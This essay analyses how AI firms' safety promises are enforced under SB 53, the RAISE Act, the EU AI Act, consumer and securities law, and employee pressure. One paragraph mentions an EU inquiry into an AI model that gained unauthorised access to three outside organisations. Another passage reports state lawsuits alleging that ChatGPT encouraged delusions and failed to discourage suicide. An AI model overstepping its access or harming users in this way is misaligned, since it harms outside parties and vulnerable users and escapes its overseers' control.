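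An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final version cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In the invented example, New York would need to prove eight violations to take back the $20 million. The supervising office is new and got its first full-time hire only in September, according to Spangler (2026), *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The state's Attorney General has since set up a separate unit to lead enforcement, as StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports. Congress could still override both states' laws.

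In the European Union (EU), the AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose, whatever the developers' own policies say. One way to meet those obligations is to follow the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice. A company that doesn't sign must show in other ways that it complies, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

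| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January | In force from 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| What the company must follow | Its own framework | Its own framework | Duties in the Act, with the code as one way to meet them |
| Who can act on a breach | California's Attorney General | New York's Attorney General | The European Commission |
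| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

A fine of 3% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue would be about $138 million. The European Commission can also evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a company just for refusing to answer its questions, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). However, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when these powers began.

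The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it got its powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). This was also just weeks after widely publicised security incidents at several AI companies (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The timing is weak evidence that the incidents prompted the requests, because the office could not have acted much earlier. The requests also asked about copyright, which had nothing to do with the incidents.

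Public attention may have mattered more when the EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face hack and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient, and that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open before the end of the month.

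Even with these powers, the Commission depends on what companies tell it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which campaign groups and researchers warn that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to independently check companies' claims about computing power and test results.

### Changing the promise before breaking it

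A company that finds a commitment inconvenient can often remove it instead of breaking it. Under SB 53, a company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not need anyone's permission, and no official has to accept the justification. New York has the same rule.

SB 53 probably cannot punish the best-documented withdrawal of a safety commitment, Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026. Even if the law had covered the company's old promise to pause, it would have required Anthropic only to publish the new policy with its reasons, which Anthropic did.

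The 30 days allowed for publishing a change could also leave the public unaware, when a model is released, that a safeguard has been dropped. Suppose a company drops a safeguard from its framework on 1 March and releases a model without it on 10 March. Read literally, the law gives the company until 31 March to publish the change. A court might well reject this reading, since the public framework still contained the safeguard on the day of the release. The company must also publish a report with the model summarising how it followed the framework, so an attentive reader might notice the change sooner.

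A company can also keep its boldest promises out of the framework. SB 53 requires the framework to cover ten subjects, but the company doesn't have to include everything it has said in blog posts, interviews or agreements with governments.

SB 53 still makes it harder for companies to weaken their safety commitments quietly. Firms that missed their climate targets could stop mentioning them, and hundreds did. A large AI developer in California has to announce and explain any material change to its commitments, and may not mislead people about whether it followed the old ones. This gives groups like the Midas Project something definite to report. But the Attorney General can enforce only a company's current commitments. Preventing the company from replacing them with weaker ones would take a different kind of law, such as the EU's, or pressure from people who object.

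### What companies tell their customers

State consumer-protection laws forbid a business to deceive its customers, and they apply to all its safety claims, including those it makes voluntarily. When a state sues, it generally has to show that a claim was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. It does not need to find a customer who read the claim and relied on it.

The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI under such a law in June 2026, also alleging that ChatGPT is a public nuisance and seeking to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported the same month that other states were investigating the company, which said it was cooperating. Eight more states sued on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that OpenAI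 presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young users, and the states have yet to prove their case.

These suits could happen without anyone knowing what is in the Preparedness Framework. Users and their families could notice the alleged harm directly, as fire-alarm oversight requires, and the states sued after it had become news. The same law would be harder to use against a company that secretly neglected the security of its model weights. Few customers think about model weights when they choose a chatbot, so a state would struggle to show that a misleading statement about them mattered to consumers. SB 53 partly fills this gap by banning misleading statements about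 catastrophic risk whether or not they affect what anyone buys.

Private citizens have also tried to make OpenAI keep its promises. Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit to pause the company's products in Hawaii until it took safety measures it had itself called necessary. These included restoring an earlier commitment to devote 20% of its resources to safety research. One of the legal grounds was public nuisance, a very general claim, because no law directly entitles an ordinary person to enforce such a commitment.

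### Investors

Investors have money at stake and can pay analysts to read what other people don't. Since November 2026 they have been able to buy Anthropic's shares on the stock market, which gives the company new legal duties. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a material falsehood or misleading omission in the company's registration document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. To sue over later statements, investors generally have to prove intent or recklessness.

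Investors' claims can be far larger than SB 53's penalties. If investors bought 10 million shares at $100 each in an offering whose documents misdescribed the company's safeguards, and the price fell to $80 when the misstatement was revealed, they could claim up to $200 million. But if investors ignore a broken promise and the price does not fall, they have no loss to recover. Firms that missed their climate targets saw no significant change in their share prices on average.

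Securities law also punishes deception, and a company that honestly says in October that it intends to follow a policy has not deceived anyone if it drops the policy in March, though it may have to disclose the change if investors would consider it important. These rules give lawyers a reason to word commitments cautiously. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's October filing makes most of its proposed steps to slow frontier AI depend on the rest of the industry. The filing also warns that the company's reputation could suffer if models develop too fast for adequate safety measures. An investor who later complained that safety had fallen behind would have trouble claiming to have been misled.

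Shareholders can't easily vote for stricter promises. Fortune reported in October that Anthropic's seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. This arrangement could protect the company's commitments from investors who want faster growth, but it also prevents other investors from enforcing them.

Many other companies tell investors little about AI. Just Capital, which rates companies on issues the public cares about, reviewed AI disclosures by 1,002 of the largest American companies in August 2026. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports that 498 of them disclosed nothing on any of nine issues, such as human oversight and data protection. Only 10% had published a policy or principles on preventing harm, deception or manipulation. The most common disclosure, made by 26%, was that the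 board oversees AI, and nearly half of those companies disclosed nothing else.

Most of these companies use AI but do not develop frontier models, so the figures are better evidence of general corporate habits than of frontier safety policies. Companies may also not follow the policies they publish, or may do more than they disclose. Just Capital offers companies a product that compares their disclosures, which gives it a reason to stress the gap. Still, we would expect companies to disclose far more if investors had been pressing hard for this information.

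### Employees

Employees can learn of a broken promise before anyone else, and a company that depends on scarce specialists has to care what they think. In the best-known early success, thousands of Google employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. The protest began inside the company, but the press had covered it for weeks before Google gave way. Google dropped the weapons promise in February 2025.

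In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that departing OpenAI employees had to sign agreements never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Within days, OpenAI said it would not enforce the agreements. Some staff had known about the terms well before then, but that had not been enough to change the policy. In March 2026, employees who questioned OpenAI's Pentagon contract helped win an amendment, but angry customers were also deleting the app at the time.

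Staff can also influence the law. In June 2024 a group of mostly current and former OpenAI employees argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that AI companies had financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. A California State Assembly analysis quoted the letter in explaining the need for SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but SB 53, with its whistleblower protections, became law a year later. The letter had asked for more, including protection for employees who go public after other channels fail.

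Public warnings can also become evidence. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a private suit over ChatGPT, argues that OpenAI knew its product was dangerous. It cites a warning from OpenAI's own top safety researchers that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Six days later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Staff concern may well have contributed, possibly before the Axios report. But Anthropic had also just faced a hostile public statement and a stock-market launch, so we can't tell how much employees influenced the decision.

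The known cases probably exaggerate how much employees need publicity, because a company that gives in to a private objection has little reason to announce it. There should soon be better evidence on one channel, whistleblower reports under California's SB 53. From January 2027, the state's Attorney General must produce a yearly anonymised summary of the reports it has reviewed, which should at least show whether anyone is making them.
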